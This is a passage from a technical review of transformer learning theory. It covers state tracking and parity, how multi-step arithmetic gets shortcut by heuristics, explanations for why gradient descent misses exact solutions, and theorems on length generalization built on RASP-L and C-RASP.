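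When a model composes eight rearrangements in pairs, position 2 holds the combined effect of the first two after one round. Replacing the vectors at positions 1 and 2 is enough to change the answer. After two rounds, the replacement has to extend through position 4, and after three rounds through position 8, so the number of positions that must be replaced doubles each round. That number would grow by only one per layer in a model that applies one rearrangement per layer, and it would jump to the full sequence length after a few layers in a model that uses a fixed-depth solution.

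Li and colleagues found the doubling pattern in every type of model they describe, on both tasks. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the current state from a layer's vectors. The share of states the probes predicted correctly grew roughly exponentially with depth, as one would expect from pairwise composition. They found no evidence of step-by-step tracking, which could have covered only about a dozen of the 100 rearrangements in 12 layers.

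Some models used pairwise composition for everything, which the paper calls the associative algorithm. The others first worked out whether the overall rearrangement was even or odd, then used pairwise composition for the rest. That first step is the parity problem again, because it only requires counting the odd rearrangements in the sequence. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders, leaving 3 of 6 for three objects and 60 of 120 for five.

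| | Associative models | Parity-first models |
|---|---|---|
| Order of learning | Parity and full order improve together | Parity over all 100 positions, then the full order |
| Where a probe can read parity | At the last layer or nowhere | From early layers on |
| Highest score for a head that attends to odd rearrangements | 3% for three objects, 6% for five | 90% for three objects, 84% for five |
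| Failure on longer sequences | Parity and full order fail at the same length | The full order fails before parity does |

The score in the third row is the share of sequence lengths at which an attention head gives clearly more weight to odd rearrangements than to even ones. This score, the probes and the patching each measure something different but sort the models in the same way, which is fairly strong evidence for two different mechanisms. Li and colleagues caution that these signs are necessary for an algorithm but do not prove that the model uses it. They suspect that the later composition step in the parity-first models relies partly on heuristics or memorization.

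Both groups were nearly perfect up to about the training length, and then their accuracy fell steeply. The associative models generally stayed accurate to greater lengths. In a small experiment that lengthened the training sequences in stages, all five models were perfect after training on the first 25 rearrangements, even though they worked differently. The two associative models could then make the step to length 50, but the three parity-first models could not.

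Sometimes only the order of the training data decided which mechanism a model learned. Model size had little effect. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-first mechanisms, while Pythia models tended to become associative if they had been pretrained on text and parity-first if they had not. Li and colleagues could also steer the outcome by training models on a different task first. Models first trained to predict parity became parity-first, while those first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents with changing topics always became associative.

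None of the models used a full fixed-depth solution for three objects, although one exists that tracks one parity and one count modulo 3. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) leaves open the question of when gradient descent leads to such algebraic solutions rather than to composing the steps in sequence or in parallel.

### Multi-step arithmetic

Transformers do learn step-by-step computation when the number of steps is small enough to fit into the layers. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23. A typical problem is a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, and the model has to give c without writing anything else. The training problems had one to five steps. To rule out recall of intermediate results, the researchers made sure that no test problem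 began with the same two steps as a training problem.

When the equations always appeared in the order of the calculation, the model solved every test problem with up to five steps. It also solved 99% of problems with six steps and nearly 90% with seven, though it hadn't trained on either length.

Lin and colleagues used activation patching to see how the model solved the problems. The influence of an early number moved from the end of one equation to the end of the next, reaching later layers as it went. They then changed the early numbers without changing an intermediate result, for example by replacing a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5 with a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10. Once d had been computed, the replacement had little effect, so the later steps must have been using the value of d and not the original numbers. Finally, they limited how far back attention could reach. Each equation took up six tokens, and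 with a window of six the model could no longer solve the problems. Its accuracy quickly recovered once the window included results from the previous equation.

A second model was trained on the same kind of problem with the equations shuffled. It still solved all two-step problems but only about 40% of those with five steps. Almost all of its mistakes came from equations that subtract a variable, such as b = 3 − a. Its accuracy on five-step problems was 90 to 92% without such an equation and 9 to 20% with one. With two or more, it was about 4%, which is what guessing among 23 answers would give.

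Lin and colleagues concluded that the model was adding up the numbers with the signs in front of them. For the problem above, this gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct, and the order of the equations makes no difference. But if the second equation is b = 3 − a, the 6 and the 2 have to change sign, so adding the numbers with their written signs gives the wrong answer. Patching a larger, pretrained model on three-step problems supported this explanation. The token for a variable affected the answer only when the equation subtracted that variable.

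Once the equations are in order, this task also has an exact parallel solution. Each number changes sign once for every later equation that subtracts the running variable, so its final sign depends on whether the count of those equations is odd or even. This is essentially the problem of the tram that reverses direction, on a circle with 23 stops. The model had learned to add the numbers but not to work out their signs, which is a heuristic on this data.

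Rare training examples explain part of the failure. Four of the five steps could subtract a variable, each with a chance of one in four, so only one five-step problem in 256 did so in all four. The larger pretrained model got 2 to 8% of these right at first. It got about 25% with twice as many problem templates, and 44 to 47% when the number of five-step templates was then increased tenfold. Accuracy was still rising with more data, and 44% is ten times better than guessing, so the experiment does not establish a limit, although Lin and colleagues take the results as a sign that more data does not fix the underlying flaw. Rarity cannot explain all of the failure, because the smaller model also failed on most problems that subtract a variable exactly once, which make up about 42% of five-step problems.

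Lin and colleagues also gave three-step problems to four large language models from 2024 and told them to answer directly. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two of the equations subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables, so the number of steps alone cannot explain the drop. One would expect this pattern if GPT-4o was adding up signed numbers, but Lin and colleagues could examine only its answers.

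## Why does gradient descent miss solutions that exist?

Many of the models in the last section had enough layers for an exact solution but learned something else. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them a little in the direction that most reduces the loss. The loss measures how wrong the model's answers are on its training examples. Each adjustment depends only on how the loss changes close to the current weights, so gradient descent moves towards a solution elsewhere only if the loss slopes down in that direction.

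Researchers have proposed four explanations that are precise enough to test. The weights that solve a task may be so sensitive to small changes that training cannot converge to them. The answer may be unpredictable until the model combines many tokens at once. The training data may reward a heuristic more than the algorithm. Or training may favour functions that take little computation.

### Solutions that are too fragile to find

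Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty of parity to its sensitivity. The sensitivity s(x, f) of a function f on a string x is the number of bits in x that would change the answer if flipped. Average sensitivity is the mean over all 2^n strings of length n:

as(f) = (1/2^n) · Σ s(x, f).

Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity on n bits has an average sensitivity of n. Majority, the task of saying whether a string has more 1s than 0s, is much less sensitive because a single bit matters only when the counts are nearly equal. Of the 32 strings of five bits, 20 have two or three 1s, and each of these has three bits that would change the result if flipped. The other 12 strings have none, so the average is 60/32, or about 1.9, compared with 5 for parity. The average for majority grows in proportion to the square root of n and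 is about 8 at 101 bits.

Transformers have trouble with sensitive functions because attention averages over its inputs. Flipping one bit of a long string barely changes the average, but for parity the rest of the network has to turn that small change into the opposite answer. It can do this with large weights or with layer normalization, which divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries. If the entries are nearly equal, the standard deviation is close to zero, so the division greatly magnifies any small difference.

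Hahn and Rofin prove that a sensitive function requires large weights, strong magnification or both. The requirement grows roughly with the square root of n for parity, but their bound for majority does not grow with n.

Layer normalization magnifies the differences between a vector's entries only while those entries are almost equal. A small random change to the weights usually makes them less equal, which reduces the magnification, and the network then computes a different and much less sensitive function.

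Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility by sharpness, the average squared change in the output when the weights as a whole move a small distance ρ in a random direction. If the outputs are +1 and −1 and the network is wide compared with its depth, the sharpness on very long inputs is at least about as(f)/n, however small ρ is. For majority, this bound falls towards zero as n grows. For parity it is 1, the same change as if every output became 0, halfway between the two answers. So even a tiny random change to the weights typically ruins parity on long enough inputs.

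Such a solution lies in a narrow minimum of the loss. Training can step over it, and gradient descent tends to settle in flatter regions. The same sensitivity to small errors in the weights explains failures on longer inputs, because weights that are very slightly off may be good enough at length 30 but useless at length 300.

Hahn and Rofin's experiments fit this account. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each function and length, and discarded the runs that did not converge. The parity solutions became steadily sharper as the strings got longer. Solutions for majority, the first bit and the mean were orders of magnitude flatter, and their sharpness changed little with length. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness rose rapidly just as the loss fell to zero.

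They also trained models on some of the outputs of random functions of ten bits. When the models filled in the missing outputs, the resulting functions were less sensitive than the original ones.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points to the MLP as another source of sharpness. If a model computes parity by counting, the zigzag function its MLP uses to turn the count into parity has high curvature, which should make the loss more sharply curved too.

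The theorem has limits that matter for the results in the last section. It holds for very long inputs and does not give the length at which parity becomes too hard. It describes the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it. It covers models with a single output and unmasked attention, whereas Liu and colleagues' models output the parity after every bit. The parity of the first two or three bits has low sensitivity, so those labels may have given training an easy place to start. As Altabaa and colleagues note, the theory applies only to Boolean functions on uniformly random bits.

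Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) look at the sensitivity of every string instead of the average in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has, at every sufficiently large length, many strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such strings, so the weights that compute it at all lengths have zero volume in the space of possible weights. This is a bias of the architecture, because a Boolean function chosen at random lacks such strings about 37% of the time.

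But the theorem also rules out the function that returns the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the answer, and transformers learn this function reliably at moderate lengths. The theorem may take effect only at lengths longer than those used in practice. For a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, like Llama 7B, the guaranteed number of insensitive strings exceeds the total number of strings when the input is shorter than about 530 bits, so the guarantee cannot hold there. The proof is also about random weights. Kövér and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to reach functions that are so rare at the start, and the bias persisted in the models they trained, but they do not prove that it always persists.

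Parity may also be hard for another reason. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) analyses parity in a tree tensor network, a simpler model that combines small tables of numbers along a tree. No bad local minimum blocks training in this model. But from a half-learned state, every downhill path is extremely flat at first, and becomes flatter as the number of bits grows, so gradient descent would make almost no progress. The result does not cover transformers, but it shows that failed training does not imply bad local minima.

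### Answers that depend on many tokens at once

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study what a model needs for weak learning, which means doing slightly better than guessing. The advantage over guessing may shrink as the input gets longer, but only polynomially, for example as 1/n².

Their measure is the globality degree. It is the smallest number k of input tokens that carry a usable amount of information about the answer, when combined with a count of how often each token occurs in the whole input. Formally, some set S of k positions must satisfy

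I(X[S], P; Y) ≥ 1/n^c

for some constant c. Here X[S] stands for the tokens at those positions, P for the table of counts and Y for the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The definition supplies the counts for free, and a head that averages over the input can compute them in one step.

Abbe and colleagues built the cycle task to have a high globality degree. The input lists the links of a graph whose 2n points form either one ring or two rings of n points each. The task is to determine whether two given points are connected. The two points are always n links apart if there is one ring, and in different rings if there are two.

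With n = 3, this is like asking whether six people holding hands form one circle or two circles of three. Seeing any two handclasps does not help, because any given pair is equally likely in both cases. In general, any n − 1 links have the same distribution in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. Counting tokens does not help either, because every point occurs in exactly two links.

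GPT-2-type models with about 10, 25 and 85 million parameters trained on 512 new graphs at every step. The number of training steps needed rose roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model failed from n = 7 on, even after 100,000 steps and about 51 million graphs. Three rounds of doubling would cover a path of seven links, so the number of serial steps does not explain the failure.

A plausible reason is that the early gradient mostly reflects how small groups of tokens relate to the answer. If no small group carries any information about the answer, the gradient provides no useful signal. *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024), a follow-up to *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* that deals with images, predicts that the amount of training needed grows as n^k, where n is the number of tokens and k is the globality degree. With 100 tokens, n^k is 10,000 for a degree of 2 and 10^20 for a degree of 10.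 In an image version of the cycle task, a model needed at least 70% of the image to gain any information about the answer. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, 10% was enough.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can weakly learn a task efficiently if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. The conjecture covers transformers of polynomial size that start from random weights, and it excludes some unusual input distributions. The evidence for the general conjecture comes from experiments.

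Abbe and colleagues prove only one direction, and only for a variant of the cycle task where the graph is either one ring of 3n points or three rings of n points, and the points come in n groups of three. On this task, gradient descent with polynomial resources and limited numerical precision cannot do even slightly better than guessing. The theorem extends to models that can write a scratchpad but get no training signal for the individual steps. Their proposed remedy, the inductive scratchpad, does provide that signal.

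The variant is another form of the three-object tracking task. The links between one group of three points and the next define a rearrangement of three objects. If all n rearrangements combined return every object to its place, there are three rings. If they move every object, there is one ring. According to the theorem, a model trained only on final answers cannot learn to distinguish these outcomes.

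Yet the models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained did learn to track three objects, probably because they got a label after every rearrangement. The first label depends on only one rearrangement and the second on only two, so a model can build on the early states to learn the later ones.

### Training data that reward a heuristic

A transformer can learn the wrong solution to a task even when the task's globality degree is low. In ordinary random graphs, connected points tend to have more links, so a point's degree (its number of links) gives some information about connectivity. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on random graphs with 24 points and 24 links, and it was right more than 80% of the time after about 2,000 steps. Their tests suggest it relied on degrees rather than following paths.

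In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) examine how training comes to favour such a heuristic. They trained a standard two-layer transformer on random graphs of 20 points, where each pair had an 8% chance of being linked. The model received a list of each point's neighbours and had to predict, for every pair of points, whether a path connected them. It got every pair right in nearly all new random graphs, but in almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-point chains, or of two separate ten-point clusters with every point linked to all the others in its cluster.

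Two layers are enough for those chains. Suppose each point starts with a list of the points within one link, including itself. In an attention layer, the score between two points can be positive whenever their lists overlap, which happens if they are at most two links apart. The layer can then add the second point's list, which reaches one link further, to the first point's list, which now covers everything within three links. In the second layer, these longer lists overlap if the points are at most six links apart. Adding the other point's list extends the reach by three more links to nine, which is the distance between the ends of a ten-point chain.

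Each layer thus triples the reach, so L layers can handle graphs of diameter up to 3^L. The diameter is the longest of the shortest paths between connected points. Ye and colleagues prove this for a simplified transformer that stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to the existing vector. They also prove that the limit is exact if the weights are not negative. A two-layer model, for example, will always fail on some graph of diameter 10.

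The limit still appeared in training, where the weights were not forced to be non-negative. Two-layer models were more than 99% accurate on pairs up to nine links apart but unreliable beyond that, and three-layer models reached 27 links.

The trained weights treated all points approximately alike. Weights that do so exactly can be split into two parts. One part combines information only between points whose lists overlap, so it follows paths. The other sums information from the whole graph, which in effect multiplies the degrees of the two points. This second part is a useful heuristic on random graphs, because two points with many links usually both belong to the one large cluster. It fails on two separate clusters of ten points, where every point has nine links but half of the pairs are unconnected.

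Both parts grow at the start of training, since both give the right answer for easy pairs. After that, the heuristic's growth depends on the training data. If a graph has two disconnected pieces, the heuristic wrongly connects points in different pieces, so training weakens it. But if the shortest path between two points has ten links, a two-layer model cannot find the path and only the heuristic can give the right answer, so every such pair strengthens the heuristic. Ye and colleagues prove that the heuristic part disappears if disconnected graphs weaken it more than connected ones strengthen it.

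This suggested that removing all training graphs with a diameter above nine would help. A standard two-layer transformer trained on the remaining graphs solved the two-chain graphs that the earlier model had failed on, and it also did better on the two clusters. The removed graphs were too big for a model of this size, and it learned the algorithm only when they were left out of training.

In the simplified model, a small share of training graphs beyond the limit did no harm as long as the path-following part accounted for more than about 90% of the sum of the squared weights. But a one-layer model, whose limit is three links, failed on longer chains when its training graphs were too easy, with diameters of at most two. It did best when the training graphs went up to its limit and no further.

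One result is harder to fit to the theory. Before they restricted the data, Ye and colleagues also tried models with more layers, and these failed on the chains and clusters too. Three layers are enough for every graph with 20 points, since no two connected points can be more than 19 links apart, so graphs beyond the model's limit cannot explain this failure. A lack of graphs near the limit might explain it, because a random graph with 20 points rarely contains a very long path.

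The same idea helps explain the arithmetic models that Lin, Xie and colleagues studied, since adding up signed numbers gave the right answer on much of the training data. A model of the same size solved equally long problems when the equations were in order, so depth was less of an obstacle in arithmetic than it was for points ten links apart.

### A bias towards cheap computations

*Algorithmic Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) starts with a test for whether a model has learned an algorithm. A model that has learned one should not have to relearn the task for every new input size. It may need some adjustment, because attention spreads over more tokens as inputs get longer, but this should take little additional training.

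They define algorithmic capture in two stages. The model first trains on a fixed number of examples of size up to T₀. For any larger size T, it then gets

C · log(T/T₀)

further examples, where C is a constant. It has captured the algorithm if, for every T above T₀, this is enough to give the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ. If going from size 16 to size 32 takes 1,000 extra examples, for instance, then going from 16 to 1,024 may take only 6,000, because it involves six doublings.

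The theory concerns infinitely wide transformers, which can express any function, so a failure to learn cannot come from a lack of expressive power. In the simplest version of this limit, the output of the trained network is a weighted sum over its P training examples:

f(X) = Σ α(i) · K(X, X(i)).

K measures how similar the new input X is to the training example X(i), as the architecture represents them, and the α(i) are weights fixed by training. Estimating K takes on the order of T³ operations. Under the definition of capture, P grows only logarithmically with T, so computing the whole sum takes little more than T³ operations.

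A network that had captured an algorithm would therefore give a way to solve most instances of the problem in about T³ steps (formally, T^(3+ε) for any ε above zero). If no method can do that, the network cannot have captured the algorithm. The bound falls to T^(2+ε), essentially the time one forward pass takes, if a finite network can closely approximate the infinite one with a width that depends on the number of training examples but not on T. Davidovich and Ringel support this assumption with an approximate calculation.

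In experiments with ordinary finite transformers, two tasks met the definition and two did not:

| Task | What the model has to do | Extra examples needed as T grows | Cost of a standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Find the earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token after it | At most logarithmic | About T |
| Sorting | Write a list of numbers in order | At most logarithmic | About T log T |
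| Shortest path | Find the shortest route between two points in a graph | Faster than linear | About T log T |
| Minimum cut | Find the cheapest set of links whose removal separates two points | Faster than linear | About T² log T |

Models with 4 layers and models with 40 layers both failed on the two graph tasks, and the bound does not explain why. Finding a shortest path in these graphs takes no more computation than sorting, and far less than either bound allows. Davidovich and Ringel acknowledge that explaining this result will require a more detailed account of the bias. Minimum cut is closer to the limit, but on graphs with so few edges, the standard amount of computation for it does not exceed even the tighter bound.

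The comparison is also flawed because the models wrote out intermediate steps for sorting but not for the graph tasks. They wrote the sorted list one number at a time, and training corrected every number, so each output only required finding the next-smallest number. The difference between sorting and shortest path may therefore come from the intermediate outputs and have little to do with how much computation each algorithm needs.

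A function that takes little computation is not necessarily learnable. Parity takes only T steps, and Davidovich and Ringel mention that the parity of a few unknown bits is easy to compute but hard to learn. Their bound can rule out some algorithms that require a lot of computation, but it gives no reason to expect success with those that require little.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

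The table compares what sensitivity and globality predict with training results on several tasks. The variable n is the number of bits, except in the cycle task, where it is the distance between the two points.

| Task | Average sensitivity | Globality degree | Do transformers learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1 | Yes, at practical lengths |
| Majority | About √n | 1 | Yes |
| Parity of three particular bits | 3 | 3 | Yes |
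| Parity of half of the bits | n/2 | n/2 | Not efficiently when n is large |
| Parity of all bits | n | 1 | With difficulty that grows with n |
| Cycle task | Not defined, as the inputs are not random bits | At least n | Only for small n |

Sensitivity and globality give conflicting results for the parity of all bits. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, but its globality is low because the definition of globality takes the number of 1s as given, and that number determines the parity. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out this conflict, and also notes that globality agrees with the paper's own theory on the cycle task.

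Altabaa and colleagues' failed parity runs are closer to what the sensitivity theory predicts, but most of Liu and colleagues' 16-layer models did learn parity. Those models were trained with a label for every bit, so it is hard to say which theory their success favours.

Otherwise, the explanations deal with different stages of training and can all be true. A high globality degree can keep a model from starting to learn. The mix of training data helps determine what it learns once it has started. Sensitivity concerns how precise the weights must be for the final solution to work, and the cost bound limits which final solutions are possible.

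The cycle task trains a model to predict whether two points in a graph are connected. It labels only one pair of points per graph, always n links apart, and training stalls. When Ye and colleagues labelled every pair, including neighbours, their models always made progress, though what they learned depended on which graphs they were trained on.

Sensitivity and globality also both explain why labels for intermediate results help. Hahn and Rofin show that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded if a model writes out the successive states of a semiautomaton. When they trained a model to write the running parity, its solutions stayed flat even at lengths of around 300. Each step of that task has a globality degree of 2 by Abbe and colleagues' measure, because the new parity depends only on the old parity and the next bit.

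Training can also fail on a task that is easy by all of these standards. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, study how transformers learn to detect whether a particular symbol occurs in a text, which takes one attention head and a linear output layer. They prove that training fails for some symbols if it updates the attention weights once and then trains only the output layer. It succeeds if it updates the output layer once before the attention weights and then finishes training the output layer. When they trained all the weights together, the output layer learned first anyway. So a failure in a theoretical model of training may come from a simplified procedure that nobody uses in practice.

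None of the four explanations gives a length at which a particular large language model will fail. The sensitivity theorem comes closest to the architecture of large language models, because it allows many layers and requires the width to be more than 12 times the depth, which Llama 7B easily satisfies. But it assumes that each position can draw on later ones and that the input is a string of random bits, neither of which is true of a large language model reading ordinary text. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues found that lower sensitivity goes with flatter minima and better robustness for non-Boolean functions too.

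The globality theorem assumes random starting weights and attention in both directions. Large language models use masked attention, which Abbe and colleagues expect to make some tasks of high globality easier. Further training also starts from pretrained weights, which may already let a model follow one link and so leave it less to learn than a model with random weights. Li, Guo and Andreas saw a related effect when pretraining on text changed which tracking mechanism their Pythia models learned.

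The study of connectivity mostly tested models with one to three layers, and its formula is of little use for very deep ones. At 80 layers, 3^L is about 10^38, so no training example could exceed the limit if the model used all its layers for this task. The finding about easy examples is more relevant at that scale. A deep model may see thousands of problems that take two or three steps for every one that takes twenty, and relying on a heuristic that works on the short ones then raises its training loss very little.

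## Which learned solutions still work on longer inputs?

Many functions agree on every string of up to 50 symbols but differ on longer ones, so examples of up to 50 symbols alone cannot determine what a model will do with longer inputs. Length generalization depends on which of these functions the architecture and training procedure favour.

### Short programs in RASP-L

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict which tasks transformers can generalize to longer inputs. Their method uses RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. Each RASP operation takes a whole sequence and either applies a function to every position separately, as an MLP does, or combines values from several positions, as an attention head does. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has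 a fixed number of layers.

Some RASP programs describe computations that a transformer can represent but can hardly learn. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L (the L stands for "learnable"). Its variables hold only small integers. A program can check which of two positions comes first and move to the next or previous position, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Position vectors that let a model halve positions up to 20 don't extend naturally to position 50.

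According to their conjecture, a transformer that has fully learned its training data is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes that solution.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out every shorter program that goes wrong on longer inputs.

Zhou and colleagues propose that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. They offer this as a rule for prediction and do not claim that the trained weights resemble the program.

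Short programs exist for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Transformers trained from scratch generalized to longer inputs on all four. On the counting task, models trained on lengths up to 60 were nearly perfect at length 150. They did not generalize at all when every training sequence had the same length, which is consistent with the third condition.

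Zhou and colleagues could find no simple RASP-L program for parity, addition or copying strings with repeated symbols. On parity and addition, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training. Copying does have a simple program if no symbol repeats, because the model can find the last symbol it wrote in the original string and copy the one after it. If symbols repeat, the last symbol written may appear in several places, so the model has to keep track of exact positions.

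Changing the format of a task can make it solvable by a short program. Zhou and colleagues put a marker letter before each digit in addition problems, so that the model could match digits by letter instead of by position. They also had it write the answer starting from the last digit, which makes carrying easier. With these changes, models from most training runs could add 50-digit numbers once the training problems went beyond 40 digits. With the answer in the usual order, models failed on carries that ran through more digits than any in training. They did better when the training data contained more long carries.

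Abbe and colleagues doubt that a short RASP program makes a task easy to learn, because a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together. Their doubt is compatible with the RASP-L conjecture, which applies only to models that have already fitted their training data. A more serious weakness is that RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that a task has no short program.

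### The theorem of Huang and colleagues

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the conjecture into a theorem about an idealized learner. For each n, the learner sees the correct output for every input of length up to n/2. It considers all transformers that can read n tokens and that reproduce these outputs exactly. From this set, U(n), it picks a transformer T(n) whose complexity R is almost as low as possible:

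R(T(n)) ≤ 1/n + inf R(T), over all T in U(n).

R is the sum of the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty on attention that depends only on position. The penalty discourages accidental attention between positions too far apart to have occurred together in training.

The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent. The first is that a single "limit transformer" computes the task at every length and uses positions only in periodic ways, such as checking whether a position is even, or local ways, such as looking at the previous token. The second is that the complexity of the learner's choices stays bounded and, for every n above some threshold N₀, the transformer it chooses after training on inputs of length up to n/2 is correct on all inputs of length up to n.

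The proof relies on the number of candidate algorithms being finite, which holds if their complexity is bounded. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some input, and the data rule it out once they include that input. Once the data include inputs beyond a certain length, only correct algorithms remain.

This learner perfectly fits all of the roughly two quadrillion bit strings of length up to 50 and finds a solution of nearly minimal complexity. Gradient descent trains on a small sample, may fail to fit it, and does not minimize R. The closest link between the two is that standard random starting weights tend to keep the position penalty bounded in wide models. The theorem gives no value for N₀, so it cannot show that training on length 50 is enough for any particular task. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that the guarantees for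 a later extension, C*-RASP, also rest on an idealized learner.

### A program for brackets and none for parity

To find tasks that meet the theorem's condition, Huang and colleagues use C-RASP, a language for programs that count. A program can count how many positions up to the current one satisfy a condition. It can add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results of the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". Limit transformers can run every C-RASP program, including programs that use periodic and local conditions on positions, so the theorem's guarantee applies to any task that a C-RASP program can solve.

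This program checks whether a string of brackets is balanced. Its answer is the value of the last line at the last position.

1. Open(i) = the number of "(" up to position i
2. Close(i) = the number of ")" up to position i
3. Bad(i) = true if Close(i) > Open(i)
4. BadCount(i) = the number of positions j up to i where Bad(j) is true
5. Balanced(i) = true if BadCount(i) = 0 and Open(i) = Close(i)

For the string ())( the values of Open are 1, 1, 1, 2 and those of Close are 0, 1, 2, 2. The totals match at the end, but the third bracket closes too early, so BadCount is 1 and the program rejects the string. The same five lines also work on a string of four thousand brackets.

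A C-RASP program can count the 1s in a string, but it has no operation for the remainder after division by 2, and Huang and colleagues prove that no combination of its other operations can replace it. Consider programs that do not use positions, run on strings made up only of 1s. Suppose that, from some length on, every condition inside a count is always true or always false. Each count then either rises by one with every further symbol or stays the same, so any sum of counts follows a straight line and crosses a threshold at most once. A comparison between counts therefore also settles on "true" or "false". Applying this argument to each level of counting in turn shows that every such program eventually accepts all longer strings of 1s or rejects them all, so none can compute parity, which alternates with each added 1.

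A program that can check whether a position is even would solve parity on strings of 1s. Huang and colleagues rule out this shortcut by putting blocks of 0s around each 1. The blocks are long enough that local conditions never reach another 1. Their length also puts every 1 at the same point of every period, so position doesn't help the program.

This does not quite prove that the idealized learner fails on parity, because limit transformers might be able to compute some things that C-RASP cannot. Huang and colleagues prove directly that it fails on addition and on copying arbitrary strings. In a limit transformer of the required kind, the number of bits passed from the first half of an input to the second grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, but copying a random 1,000-bit string requires all 1,000 bits. This argument does not apply to parity, which requires only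 one bit about the first half.

### How long must the training inputs be?

The theorem shows only that a threshold exists, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate it in general. The paper assumes a learner that knows an upper limit on the size of the correct program and sees every string up to some length. To identify the program, the learner needs strings long enough to tell apart any two programs within that limit that compute different things. No algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for C-RASP programs with two or more levels of counting, or for the corresponding transformers with two or more layers.

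For any polynomial equation in whole numbers, the proof by Yang and colleagues constructs a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its different symbols solve the equation. If the equation has no solution, the program is equivalent to one that rejects every string. If the length limit could be calculated, we could determine whether any given equation has a solution by checking whether the program accepts any string up to that length. Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can determine this for all equations.

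This is a worst-case result, and ordinary tasks may need only short strings. Chen and colleagues had shown in 2025 that, with one level of counting, the required length grows only polynomially with the largest constant in the program. Yang and colleagues also found that for fixed-precision transformers the required length is at most exponential in the size of the program, and some programs need strings that long.

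Program size also helps explain why transformers can fail to generalize on a task that has a C-RASP program. Parity restricted to strings with at most k ones has such a program for every k, yet *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers fail to generalize on it even at k = 50. The program can list the allowed counts (0, 2, 4 and so on, up to 50 when k = 50), so its size grows in proportion to k. The threshold task of checking whether a string has more than 50 ones only requires writing down the number 50, which takes six binary digits. The paper proves that a number of training strings exponential in k is enough for restricted parity, while a polynomial number is enough for the threshold task. In its experiments, models generalized much better on the threshold task. Both bounds are upper limits, so restricted parity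 may need fewer examples.

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, convert C-RASP programs directly into numbers of examples. Their learner, called Guess and Check, draws random weights until they fit all the training data. This would take far too long in practice, but it imitates a suspected tendency of gradient descent to find solutions that occupy a large volume of weight space. A short program fits into a narrow transformer, and a wide transformer can contain this narrow one in many ways, with most of its other weights free to take any value. For a model with L layers and width d, the number of examples needed to learn the bracket task with error ε grows in proportion to

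L·d / ε.

An estimate based on the number of weights would have d² in place of d, which is a thousand times larger at width 1,000, ignoring constants. But the result only covers test strings from the same distribution as the training strings, so it gives no guarantee for longer ones.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, extend this approach to longer inputs for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings. Such a transformer behaves like a machine that never returns to a state it has left. A learned model might differ from the correct one only after a long series of state changes, and C is an upper limit on the length of that series. With N random training strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of size s, the error at every greater length is, with high probability, at most

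B / (N · a(K)), where a(K) = P(Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C).

B depends mainly on the sizes of the models. Bin(K, 1/s) is the number of successes in K attempts that each succeed with probability 1/s. The bound uses 1/s because each random symbol has at least that chance of changing the state. For two symbols and C = 20, a(K) is about one in a million at K = 20, 5% at K = 30 and 56% at K = 40. Doubling the length from 20 to 40 thus reduces the number of strings that the bound requires by a factor of almost 600,000, but doubling it again reduces the number by less than half. Henry and colleagues likewise found in experiments that, for a fixed number of training tokens, longer strings could work much better than more strings.

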